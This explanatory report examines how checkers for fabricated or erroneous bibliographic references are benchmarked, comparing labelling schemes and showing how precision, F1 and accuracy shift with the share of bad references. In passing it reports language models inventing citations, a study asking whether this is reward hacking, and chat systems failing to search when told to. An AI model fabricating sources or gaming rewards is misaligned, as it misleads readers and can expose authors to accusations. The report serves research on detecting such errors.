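# Citation verification as a benchmark task: how to test reference checkers fairly

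## What a reference checker does and how its errors are counted

A reference checker takes a bibliographic reference, the entry for one cited work in a paper's list of sources, and checks whether the work exists and whether the entry describes it correctly. Faulty references were a problem before chatbots. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) cites studies from that period that found at least one inaccuracy in 25% to 54% of references, and attributes such errors mainly to copying mistakes.

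Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, introduced a different fault, the well-formed reference to a work that doesn't exist. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had two versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and then searched for all 636 works cited. They could not find 55% of the works cited by GPT-3.5 and 18% of those cited by GPT-4. Both models are now obsolete, but fabricated references still appear. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, cite an audit that found them in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

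Many checkers have appeared since. Comparing them requires a benchmark, a set of references whose true status is already known, so that each checker's right and wrong verdicts can be counted.

### The parts of a reference

Harvard University's *Reference List Format*, a guide for students, divides a reference into four elements: author, date, title and source (the journal, book or website that carries the work). Checkers divide it into more fields. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, extract the title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year, pages, publisher, location, web link and DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that a publisher registers for a work. These descriptive fields make up the reference's metadata.

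The table below shows, field by field, the reference to Walters and Wilder's article, the same reference with a wrong year, and an invented reference.

| Field | Real reference | Wrong year | Invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | William H. Walters, Esther Isabelle Wilder | William H. Walters, Esther Isabelle Wilder | Daniel R. Hathersage, Ines Okonwe-Marsh |
| Title | Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT | Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT | Phantom sources in machine-written literature reviews across twelve faculties |
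| Year | 2023 | 2021 | 2022 |
| Journal | Scientific Reports | Scientific Reports | Scientific Reports |
| Volume, issue, article | 13(1), 14045 | 13(1), 14045 | 12(1), 30912 |
| DOI | 10.1038/s41598-023-41032-5 | 10.1038/s41598-023-41032-5 | 10.1038/s41598-022-31877-0 |

The real entry is a valid reference, and it would stay valid with "W. H. Walters" for the first author or "et al." for the second. The entry dated 2021 contains a minor error, meaning that one field is wrong but a reader can still find the article. Such errors are common. Walters and Wilder found a wrong date in 16% of the real works that GPT-4 cited.

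The last column shows a fabricated reference in which only the journal is real. This is also typical, since only 2% of the fabricated journal articles in Walters and Wilder's sample named a journal that does not exist. A familiar journal name is therefore poor evidence that an article is real. Walters and Wilder counted a work as real if they could find one that matched, or nearly matched, both the title and the authors. Other studies use different criteria.

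### Existence, correctness and support

One can ask three things about a reference: whether the work exists, whether the reference's fields are right, and whether the work supports the claim that cites it.

Suppose an essay states that GPT-4 invents most of its references and cites Walters and Wilder's article as the source. The article exists and every field in the citation is correct, but the article puts the share at 18%, so the citation fails on support. Aaron Tay, head of data services at the Singapore Management University library, points out in a 2026 article that a database match can show that a paper is real but cannot show that it supports the sentence that cites it.

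Checking support therefore requires different evidence. In the task that *Understanding before verifying* (2026) defines, the system receives the claim together with sentences from the full text of the cited paper, and returns one of three labels: accurate, minor error or major error. A "minor error" in this task is a claim that goes somewhat further than its source, not a bibliographic mistake such as a wrong year.

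A checker needs only metadata to test whether a cited work exists and whether its reference is correct. It must settle existence first, because it cannot tell which fields are wrong without knowing which work the author meant. Kim and colleagues restrict their benchmark to metadata, as does *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), which describes its task as one level before the checking of claims. From here on, this report covers existence and correctness.

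### How checkers reach a verdict

Every checker has to read a reference before it can judge it. This is easy with BibTeX, a file format that stores each field separately, and harder with a PDF. Li and colleagues report that the parsers in existing tools drop entries, cut author lists and titles in the wrong place, and sometimes add fields that aren't in the reference. These errors can lead a checker to flag a correct reference.

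The oldest method is to look up a reference by its identifier or search for it in a database. According to the documentation for Crossref's *REST API*, the public interface of a large DOI registry, a query with a DOI returns a single metadata record, which the publisher normally deposited. The simplest checker tests only whether the DOI resolves. It would pass the wrong-year reference above, whose DOI works, and it cannot check references without a DOI, which make up more than half of the valid references in Kim and colleagues' benchmark. A better checker compares the record with the reference field by field and searches by title when the identifier is missing.

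Abbonato's checker shows how a title search works. It asks Crossref for three candidate records and measures how closely each title agrees with the cited one, using the Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. With lev(a, b) for that distance and |a| and |b| for the lengths of the two titles,

similarity = 1 − lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|).

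Walters and Wilder's title has 65 characters without spaces. Omitting the word "bibliographic" gives an edit distance of 13, so the similarity is 1 − 13/65, or 80%. If the best candidate scores below 70 out of 100, or if some field disagrees, the program also queries the databases Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the author lists. It reports that the work exists if the final match score is above 50. Hallucinator, a tool that Kleber (2026) describes in *Fictional Bibliographies*, also uses no machine learning. It compares references with 13 sources, tolerates small misspellings and leaves the references it flags for a person to check. The weak point of all such tools is that a database may have no record of a real work. Abbonato notes that Crossref can lack preprints, regional journals and older publications.

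A language model can also judge a reference from memory, without access to any record. The checker is then little more than a prompt. Khajavi and colleagues gave models definitions of three labels (exact match, minor error, fabrication) and asked for a label, a score from 0 to 10 and a sentence or so of reasons. This may work for a famous paper. But to catch the wrong year in the table, the model would need to have learned the publication date of that particular article, and it has no information about works published after its training data end. Kim and colleagues found that most of the models they tested flag such recent papers too readily.

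When a model can check references with web search or database tools, its verdict depends heavily on what it does when it finds nothing. In the web-search version of their prompt, Khajavi and colleagues told the model to search for every reference and treat any it could not verify as a fabrication. Kim and colleagues allowed up to five lookups per reference and observed that the model tended to flag an entry as soon as one database returned no match, even though each database covers only part of the literature. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, found that commercial chat systems did not reliably search even when told to.

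A cascade aims to combine the advantages of both by settling the clear cases with fixed rules, which take little compute, and passing only the unclear ones to a model. Li and colleagues' system first looks in a store of records it has already verified, then follows any link in the reference, then queries scholarly databases, and finally searches the open web. Fixed rules remove differences in capitals, punctuation and known abbreviations, and mark each field as a match, a mismatch or missing. If some record matches every field in the reference, the reference passes without going to a model. All other references go to a model. In Kim and colleagues' system, the first stage is a rule-based program named bibtex-updater, which can declare a reference verified, hallucinated or uncertain, and only the uncertain ones go to the model. The rules can therefore pass a reference in either system, but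 only in Kim and colleagues' can they also reject one, so a faulty rule there can produce a false flag without any model being involved.

Real systems do not always fit one of these descriptions. Khajavi and colleagues' own checker retrieves a record from databases or the web, as a lookup tool would, but then has a model compare every reference with its record, even in clear cases.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

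Suppose a checker judges 100 references, of which 20 are bad and 80 are valid. It flags 24 and passes the other 76. The maker of the test has to state whether "bad" covers minor errors or only fabrications.

| | Bad reference | Valid reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Checker passes it | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 16 correct flags are true positives, and the 8 mistaken flags are false positives. The 4 bad references the checker missed are false negatives, and the 72 valid references it passed are true negatives. Four rates can be calculated from the table.

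- Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of bad references that the checker flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of valid references that the checker flags: 8 of 80, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 16 of 24, or about 67%. Some papers use the name positive predictive value.
- Prevalence is the share of bad references among all those checked: 20 of 100, or 20%. It describes the pile of references and owes nothing to the checker.

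In this example, one flag in three is wrong even though the false-positive rate is only 10%. This is because precision compares the two numbers in the top row, and valid references, which can be falsely flagged, outnumber bad ones four to one.

Everything above treats a flag as the "positive" result, as Shi and colleagues do. Crossref's *How good is your matching?*, a blog post on linking metadata to the right records, instead treats a successful match as positive. If a pass counts as the positive result in the table above, precision becomes 72 of 76, or 95%, and recall becomes 72 of 80, or 90%, even though the checker's verdicts are the same. Anyone who reads that a tool has "95% precision" therefore needs to know which result its makers counted as positive.

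The table also has no row for the answer "cannot tell". Such an answer is an abstention, and a checker's coverage is the share of references that receive a definite verdict. A checker that abstains on every hard case can have low error rates on the rest.

A small trial by Tay shows how much a checker's error count depends on whether its flags are meant to identify nonexistent works or incorrect references. Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a lookup checker. It matched 93 to real works and marked seven as especially suspicious. Tay checked the seven by hand and found that all were real works, so precision in detecting nonexistent works was zero. Recall was undefined because the sample contained no fabricated references. Some of the flags were justified, however, if the checker was meant to find incorrect references. One export had shortened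 the title "Cite Unseen" to "Unseen", and other entries had a wrong first author or year. The remaining entries were only missing a DOI or had the title of a different version of the same study.

A false flag took Tay a few minutes to check, but it can do much more harm to an author. Kim and colleagues call a flag "an accusation against a named author", and some conferences now reject papers over fabricated references. After human experts confirmed that works in the reference lists did not exist, the chairs of ACL 2026, a large computational linguistics conference, rejected more than 100 papers that they had already accepted. They called fabricating a citation a serious breach of ethics. ICLR (2026) also rejects papers over fabricated references, and its screening system flagged some references in which authors had only translated a foreign title into English.

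## Valid, slightly wrong or fabricated: where studies draw the lines

Researchers agree on how to label references that are fully correct or wholly invented, but they disagree about those that lead to a real work and describe it wrongly. Such references are common enough that the choice of label can change which checker scores best.

### The labelling schemes

Shi and colleagues use one of the strictest rules. They call a reference hallucinated unless an authoritative source matches all of its title, authors, venue, year and link or identifier, with exceptions only for formatting errors and incomplete entries. Under this rule, the reference that dates Walters and Wilder's article to 2021 is hallucinated, even though its DOI leads to the article.

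Khajavi and colleagues add a middle label, "minor error", between "exact" and "major error". An exact reference describes a real publication correctly. A reference with a minor error has one or more wrong fields but still refers to a real publication. A reference with a major error has no real publication close enough to be the one the author meant. *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs (Student Abstract)* (Misra and Udandarao, 2026) uses similar labels: valid, partially valid and hallucinated.

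It is hard to decide where a middle label should end. In their instructions to the chatbots they tested, Khajavi and colleagues classed a year that is off by one or two as minor and a year that is off by five or more as major, so a year that is off by three or four has no label. Their own checker instead uses a model to score each reference from 0 to 10, and two cut-offs turn the score into a label. The scoring guide reserves 2 and 3 for a reference that "describes a different paper or is heavily corrupted", which sounds like a major error. But the cut-off between major and minor that worked best on a tuning set of 190 references was 1.25, so a score of 2 comes out as minor unless a second model, which reviews suspicious matches, overrules it.

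Li and colleagues use twelve codes in three groups:

- Real (three codes): an exact match, a formatting variant such as initials or an abbreviated venue, or a long author list shortened with "et al."
- Potential (three codes): a nickname or transliteration such as "Kate" for "Katherine", a non-academic source such as a blog post, or a minor field, such as the page numbers, that no source records.
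- Hallucinated (six codes): an error in the title, the authors, the venue, the year, the identifier, or a minor field that some source contradicts.

The potential group separates missing evidence from contrary evidence. A page number counts as potential if no database lists it, but as hallucinated if a database contradicts it. The hallucinated group is very broad, covering both a real article cited with the wrong year and an entirely invented reference. The only difference is that the invented one usually gets several codes at once.

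HALLMARK, the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, has fourteen types of bad reference, sorted by how much work a person needs to detect them:

- Easy: a DOI that does not resolve, an invented venue, placeholder authors such as "John Doe", or a year in the future.
- Medium: real authors with an invented title, a real paper with the wrong venue, a real title with another paper's authors, a preprint cited as published, a real DOI with an invented title and authors, a mixture of two or three real papers, or an author list with most of the names missing.
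- Hard: a title that is wrong by a word or two, a realistic but wholly invented reference, or a preprint with a wrong venue and a shifted year.

Eleven of the fourteen types come from documented cases. Kim and colleagues added the other three (the mixture of papers, the shortened author list, and the preprint with a wrong venue and year) as stress tests, without having found a real instance of any. When they sorted 72 real hallucinated references into the scheme, 57 fitted a single type and 15 had several faults. All fourteen types count as hallucinated, and the scheme has no middle label.

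Two studies that count fabrications rather than rank checkers define fabrication more narrowly. In one, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asks whether models invent citations because their training rewards answers that look well sourced. For that purpose, Naboulsi counts a real work cited with the wrong year or venue as real, but a real title paired with another real work's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists. Naboulsi concedes that this is the part of the scheme most easily called arbitrary, and defends it by asking whether the reference still identifies the same work.

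In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) audited the computing-education literature. They call a reference hallucinated only if it contains "verifiably fabricated bibliographic information" and repeated searches find no matching record. An entry that omits authors or the venue does not count as hallucinated if the rest is correct and a reader can identify the work. They first used a stricter scheme, adapted from Li and colleagues, and coded 225 references as having a hallucinated author field, mostly because names were missing. They then applied the narrower definition to those 225 and another 239 suspicious references, and only 30 of the 464 met it.

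Studies can also sort citations by numerical score. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) takes the citations that a database search failed to confirm and scores each by its similarity to the closest real title. Scores of 65 to 79 are "probable real", 50 to 64 a near miss, 30 to 49 a "distant chimera", and anything lower a fabrication. Of the citations the study counted as hallucinated, 58.3% were probably real papers that narrowly missed the threshold for confirmation, and 6.0% were outright fabrications. Lowering that threshold to 65 would cut the number of hallucinated citations by more than half.

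### The same hard cases under five schemes

The table applies five of these schemes to seven kinds of reference. An asterisk marks a label that follows from a scheme's general definitions rather than from an explicit rule.

| Case | Khajavi and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Naboulsi | Denny and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year | Minor if 1–2 years off, major if 5 or more | Hallucinated | No type, unless the year is in the future | Real | Ordinary mistake |
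| Wrong venue | Minor | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Real | No explicit rule |
| Preprint cited as published | Minor* | Hallucinated* | Hallucinated | Real* | No explicit rule |
| Real title, another paper's authors | Major | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Fabricated | Hallucinated |
| Real DOI, another title | Major | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | No explicit rule | Hallucinated if the title is invented* |
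| Missing middle authors | Minor* | Hallucinated | Hallucinated if fewer than half remain | No explicit rule | Not hallucinated |
| Web page that no index covers | Major if a web search fails | Potential | Left out | Unverifiable* | Left out |

The classification schemes differ most in how they treat a wrong year. A reference that wrongly dates Walters and Wilder's article to 2021 counts as a minor error, a hallucination or a real reference, depending on the study. HALLMARK has no label for it. When Kim and colleagues turned Walters and Wilder's ChatGPT citations into test items, they dropped 34 citations of real articles because none of the fourteen types fitted. The only substantive fault in these citations was a wrong past year or an error in the volume or page numbers. As a result, one of the most common errors in real reference lists goes untested.

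A year that disagrees with the record may still be correct, because many articles appear online in one year and in print the next. Kim and colleagues found that their own rule-based program had flagged correct references for this reason. Li and colleagues create their wrong-year items by moving the date by one to five years, so a reference in their benchmark can be labeled hallucinated when its year is off by only one.

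A mistyped identifier from the preprint server arXiv can count as both a minor and a major error under the instructions that Khajavi and colleagues wrote for chatbots. The instructions list an arXiv identifier with one or two wrong digits as a minor error, and a reference that describes a different paper from the one its identifier points to as a major error. Because arXiv numbers its papers in sequence, an identifier with one wrong digit usually belongs to another paper and so fits both definitions.

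Denny and colleagues give a real example of a reference with missing authors. It cites a paper on brain imaging of programmers but lists only the first, fourth, fifth and sixth of the six authors. Li and colleagues would call this reference hallucinated, since they include deleting an author among their author errors, but Denny and colleagues would not. HALLMARK's missing-author type doesn't cover it either, because that type requires that fewer than half of the authors remain, and here four of the six do.

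All five schemes reject a real title with another paper's authors. Denny and colleagues found a reference with the correct title, venue and DOI of a paper on AI code generation, but it names three prominent researchers who did not write the paper. A reader could find the paper in seconds, but it is hard to see how anyone who had it open could have made this mistake, which is a good reason to treat it differently from a wrong year.

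Studies differ on how to treat sources that indexes do not cover, such as some web pages. Under the web-search prompt of Khajavi and colleagues, such a page counts as fabricated if the search fails, whereas Li and colleagues refer blog posts and code repositories to a person. Scholarly indexes also leave out American court opinions, so Naboulsi counts a case missing from CourtListener, a database of such opinions, as unverifiable rather than fabricated. Kim and colleagues keep only the journal articles from Walters and Wilder's set, which removes the books, chapters and websites that made up about 32% of it. This avoids ambiguous labels, but the resulting score does not measure how a checker treats such sources.

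### Titles that differ by a hyphen

HALLMARK's near-miss titles show how a strict line can produce doubtful labels. These items change one or two words of the original title and leave every other field correct. The paper's example is "Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Attention Is All You Need". Most people would call this a minor error.

Kim and colleagues make near-miss titles in six ways: replacing a word with a synonym, switching between singular and plural, switching between British and American spelling, expanding or shortening an abbreviation, adding or removing a hyphen, and dropping an article such as "the". A reference that has "self supervised" where the original has "self-supervised" therefore counts as a hallucination and belongs to the hardest tier.

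A proofreader might correct the hyphen, but a reader looking for the paper would probably not notice it, and nobody would conclude that the author had made the paper up. Khajavi and colleagues tell their checker that small differences in punctuation and spacing are not hallucinations, and Li and colleagues count differences in punctuation as harmless variants. The same reference can therefore count as valid in two benchmarks and hallucinated in a third.

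It also conflicts with the rest of HALLMARK. Kim and colleagues say that spelling and hyphenation are among the things that make hallucinations hard to define, and that they do not want to be pedantic about slips well-meaning people make. When they had a language model invent references, they discarded any whose title was at least 85% similar to a real one and whose authors overlapped by half or more, because those might be real papers. By that test, a reference whose title is only missing a hyphen would normally count as real. In the items from Walters and Wilder's set, where a reference with formatting differences is still valid, they count it as a false positive when their program flags a real work over punctuation.

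These labels affect the results. One of HALLMARK's summary scores gives hard items three times the weight of easy ones, so a checker that accepts a changed hyphen loses three times as much credit as one that misses a nonexistent DOI. The benchmark also reports a single detection rate for all near-miss titles. A low rate could mean that a checker overlooks wrong words, which is a weakness, or that it ignores changed hyphens, which most users would want. Titles that differ only in hyphenation or spelling would be more useful if labelled valid, to test whether a checker flags harmless variation.

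### One checker, three values for precision

Where a study draws the line can change a checker's score far more than improving the checker can. Suppose a checker judges 1,000 references, of which 900 are valid, 80 have minor errors and 20 are fabricated. It flags 96 references, of which 18 are valid, 60 have minor errors and 18 are fabricated.

| Treatment of minor errors | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
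|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They count as bad | 78 | 18 | 81% | 78% | 2% |
| Flagging them is a false alarm | 18 | 78 | 19% | 90% | 8% |
| They are left out | 18 | 18 | 50% | 90% | 2% |

The checker's verdicts are the same in every row. Its makers could truthfully advertise a precision of 81%, but for a conference that wanted to find only invented works, four out of every five flags would be wrong.

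Where the line is drawn can also change which checker scores higher. A second checker might give the same verdicts as the first but pass all 80 references with minor errors. It would raise 36 flags, half of them on fabricated references, so its precision would be 50% in all three rows. The first checker has higher precision if minor errors count as bad (81% to 50%), but the second does if flagging them counts as a false alarm (50% to 19%).

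### Re-scoring HALLMARK

Kim and colleagues tested whether this happens with real checkers. They picked out four of their fourteen types: the wrong venue, the preprint cited as published, the shortened author list, and the preprint with a wrong venue and year. By their account, the cited work exists in all four and only its description is wrong. These types make up 139 of the 519 hallucinated references (26.8%) in the public test set.

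They then scored 20 checker configurations in three ways: with the original labels, with the four types removed, and with every flag on those types counted as a false accusation. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines true and false positives and negatives. A perfect checker scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. The cascade in the table below runs their rule-based program, bibtex-updater, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and flags any reference that neither can resolve.

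| Checker | Share of the four types flagged | Original labels | Four types removed | Flags on them are false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 99% | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.668 |
| bibtex-updater alone | 60% | 0.738 | 0.845 | 0.688 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 86% | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.569 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 79% | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.573 |
| DOI lookup alone | 7% | 0.211 | 0.273 | 0.274 |

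Removing the four types changed the rank of 12 of the 20 configurations. Counting flags on them as false accusations instead changed the rank of 16 and put bibtex-updater ahead of the cascade. The cascade fell further because it flags nearly every reference of these types, which is correct under the original labels and wrong under the new ones. Claude Opus 4.7 narrowly overtook Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the same reason.

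The change at the top involves two systems from one team, both containing a program that the team developed alongside the benchmark, so it is weak evidence about which product to choose. The changes in rank further down are better evidence that the definition matters, since most of those systems had no part in the benchmark's design.

If anything, the experiment understates the effect. Kim and colleagues describe the other ten types as covering works that do not exist, but under their construction rules, six of the ten start from a real paper and change one field: the DOI, the venue, the year, a word or two of the title, or the authors, who are replaced by placeholders or by another paper's authors. A reader could still find nearly all of these papers. A stricter reading of "does not exist" would reclassify these six types as well, and the experiment doesn't show what the ranking would then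 be.

### Strict or lenient

Li and colleagues give the main argument for a strict rule, which is that any wrong field can deny the real authors credit or stop a reader from finding the source, and search engines then spread the faulty entry. A strict rule is also easier to apply, because labelers only have to compare fields, not judge how bad an error is. A lenient rule that accepted any reference with a real title would miss many fabrications. Of the 30 hallucinated references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 had a real title with at least some invented author names.

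The argument for a lenient line starts with the word "hallucinated", which describes the cause of an error. If a reference gives the wrong year, such as 2021, nobody can tell from the reference whether a model produced the date or an author mistyped it. Kim and colleagues themselves warn that checking metadata cannot establish intent. If a conference rejects papers for hallucinated references, counting wrong years and missing co-authors as hallucinations exposes many honest authors to a serious charge.

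The two arguments concern different uses. An author tidying a reference list before submission wants to know about every wrong field, while a program chair looking for invented works needs the narrower definition. Kim and colleagues draw the same distinction, between a copy-editor and a venue chair, and publish a label for each type of error so that others can re-score every checker under the definition they prefer. This is better than a single "hallucinated" label, which later users cannot separate into types.

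They also call for the research community to agree on a definition, which conferences are far from doing. Kim and colleagues report that the instructions for ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, count a reference as hallucinated only if no document with a similar title can be found. This excludes references with a wrong venue, a few missing authors or even a swapped author list. ICLR 2026 counted both nonexistent documents and "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information", and ACL 2026 gave no definition. The swapped author list is the hardest disagreement to settle, because all five schemes in the table above treat it as serious but ICML does not count it as hallucination.

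## The arithmetic of class balance: why a benchmark's precision does not carry over

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as a bad reference, precision would not be directly comparable across studies, because it also depends on the share of bad references in the test set. Benchmark designers choose that share, and most set it far higher than a conference or journal would encounter.

### Precision from two rates

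Let R be a checker's recall, F its false-positive rate and p the prevalence. Of n references, np are bad, and the checker flags Rnp of these. The other n(1 − p) are valid, and it flags Fn(1 − p) of those. In the ratio of right flags to all flags, n cancels:

precision = Rp / (Rp + F(1 − p)).

Kim and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the references in HALLMARK's public development set from memory. Of those 1,119 references, 606 (54%) are bad. The model had a recall of 0.916 and a false-positive rate of 0.161, so the formula gives a precision of 0.496 / (0.496 + 0.074), or 87%.

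Now suppose the same model checks 10,000 references of which 2% are bad, the rate that Kim and colleagues treat as realistic for a conference. It catches 183 of the 200 bad references and flags 1,578 of the 9,800 valid ones. Its precision is then 183 / 1,761, or about 10%.

Kim and colleagues give the precision of four models at prevalences from 0.5% to 30%. The table below adds a row for Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 54% column to their figures, both calculated with the same formula.

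| Model | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 54% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 8.8% | 16.3% | 33.4% | 51.4% | 70.4% | 80.3% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.9% | 5.6% | 10.7% | 23.6% | 39.5% | 59.5% | 71.6% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 23.0% | 38.7% | 58.7% | 70.9% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 9.7% | 18.5% | 33.7% | 46.6% | 71% |
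| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 12.6% | 24.5% | 35.7% | 61% |

A high prevalence also makes checkers look more alike. The precision of Claude Opus 4.7 is 1.4 times that of DeepSeek-V3.2 at 54% prevalence, but four times that of DeepSeek-V3.2 at 2%.

The order of the rows is the same in every column. To see why, rewrite the formula as the number of right flags per wrong flag:

right flags / wrong flags = (R / F) × (p / (1 − p)).

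R / F depends on the checker, and p / (1 − p) depends on the set of references. Changing the prevalence multiplies every checker's result by the same factor, so the checker with the higher R / F always has the higher precision. A low false-positive rate therefore does not guarantee high precision. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, plain DOI lookup has the lowest false-positive rate of the independent checkers, 4.3%, but it finds only 22% of the bad references. Its precision at 2% prevalence is 9.4%, slightly below that of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

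By the same equation, a checker with Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall could flag at most 1.9% of valid references if at least half of its flags are to be right at 2% prevalence. No system in Kim and colleagues' main comparison has a false-positive rate that low, and the lowest is 3.7%, for their own cascade.

### F1, accuracy and the checker that flags everything

Many papers rank checkers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN),

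F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) notes that true negatives do not appear in this formula. A checker gets no credit for passing a valid reference, and if the test set has few valid references, flagging them lowers the score only slightly.

A program that flags every reference has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of references that are bad, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). On HALLMARK's development set, that F1 is 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.63 on the same set, although it flags only 5% of the valid references. DeepSeek-V3.2 flags 70% of the valid references and scores 0.73. On HALLMARK's public test set, where 62% of the references are bad, flagging everything would score 0.77.

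The next table applies four measures to three of these models and to two programs that always give the same answer. The figures at 2% prevalence assume that each model keeps its recall and false-positive rate from the benchmark. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of valid references passed, so it is the same at both prevalences.

| Checker | F1 at 54% | F1 at 2% | Accuracy at 54% | Accuracy at 2% | Matthews at 54% | Matthews at 2% | Balanced accuracy |
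|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.02 | undefined | undefined | 0.50 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.98 | undefined | undefined | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.88 |

Unlike precision, F1 can rank two checkers differently at different prevalences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores far higher on F1 than Gemini 2.5 Pro at 54% prevalence but lower at 2%, where its false flags outweigh its better recall. For this reason, Kim and colleagues compare F1 scores only within one test set. This keeps the comparison consistent, but F1 still favours checkers that flag too much when most of the set is bad.

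Accuracy has the opposite fault of looking too high at low prevalence. When 2% of references are bad, a program that passes every reference is 98% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy of all three models. In a similar example by Baygin and colleagues, a rule that never gives a positive result has an accuracy of 0.990 at 1% prevalence but a balanced accuracy of 0.500.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is undefined for a program that always gives the same answer, because its formula then divides by zero. Kim and colleagues report that the coefficient changes by no more than 0.03 between their two public sets, but those sets have similar shares of bad citations, 54% and 62%. When the share is 2%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's coefficient drops from 0.76 to 0.28, and its large lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly disappears.

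### Thirteen models, 50 valid and 50 invalid references

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models to judge 100 references each, one per prompt, with web search and step-by-step reasoning switched on. Half of the references were invalid.

Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 had the highest accuracy, 56%. It flagged all 50 invalid references and 44 of the 50 valid ones, so its recall was 100%, its false-positive rate was 88%, and its precision was 50 / 94, or 53%. The paper reports "100% precision", but that figure is the recall. If only 2% of references were invalid, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 2.3%, hardly better than picking references at random.

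ERNIE's lead also depends on the benchmark having equal numbers of valid and bad references. If 2% of the references had been bad and each model's error rates on valid and bad references had stayed the same, ERNIE's accuracy would have been 14%, the lowest of the 13 models. A ByteDance model that passed 62% of the valid references would have come first with 61%.

Xu and colleagues also report that the models averaged 38% accuracy, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The 38% is the plain mean of the 13 accuracies. Pooling the results within each class is more informative, because it shows that the models flagged 69% of the valid references and 45% of the invalid ones.

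A model that flags references at random will average 50% on a balanced set, however often it flags, because it will flag about the same share of each class. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 27% on 100 references, which is much too low to be explained by ignorance or bad luck alone. Something in the choice of references or in the scoring must have lowered the models' scores.

The valid references may have been unusually hard. Xu and colleagues had checked two groups of valid references by hand: 400 that their program had passed, and 1,301 that it had flagged because it could not match them to a record. If the 50 came from the 1,301, databases and web search had already failed to find them. The invalid references include a wrong title for AugMix, a well-known paper. That title appears in 16 different papers, and a model might well take it for the real one. Xu and colleagues may also have counted unusable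 answers as wrong, which would lower the scores on both classes. They don't specify which valid references they drew or how they scored unusable answers, so the 38% is poor evidence of how well models judge ordinary references.

### How many bad references to include

Some test sets contain no valid references. *Hallucination Detector*, a 2026 paper on a checker hosted at AtomGPT.org, uses 100 confirmed fabrications from NeurIPS papers, so it presents its result as a measure of recall, not precision. Li and colleagues report that their system detected 97.1% of 957 fabricated references from rejected conference submissions, but a program that flags every reference would have detected 100%.

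| Test set | Valid | Bad | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, real fabrications | 0 | 957 | 100% |
| *Hallucination Detector* | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Khajavi and colleagues | 356 | 626 | 64% |
| Kim and colleagues, public test set | 312 | 519 | 62% |
| Kim and colleagues, public development set | 513 | 606 | 54% |
| Xu and colleagues, test of 13 models | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Shi and colleagues, generated set | 3,586 | 2,500 | 41% |
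| Shi and colleagues, real-world set | 2,889 | 467 | 14% |

These shares depend on what each study counts as a bad reference. The 626 bad references in Khajavi and colleagues' study include 300 with minor errors, and the share falls to 33% if only fabrications count. Even the lowest share in the table is about seven times the 2% that Kim and colleagues assume for a conference. Xu and colleagues counted 739 invalid citations among 2.2 million in published papers, which suggests a rate far below 2%.

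The case for a roughly balanced set is that a realistic sample contains too few bad references. If 2% of references are bad, a set with as many bad ones as HALLMARK's development set would also need 29,694 valid ones. Checking that many labels by hand would be slow. Xu and colleagues needed 16 research assistants and about a month to check 2,530 flagged citations. A benchmark that reports recall for each type of error also needs enough examples of even the rare types. Kim and colleagues calculate that if a checker catches 90% of 30 bad references, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 74% to 98%. With 10 bad references, it runs from 55% to nearly 100%.

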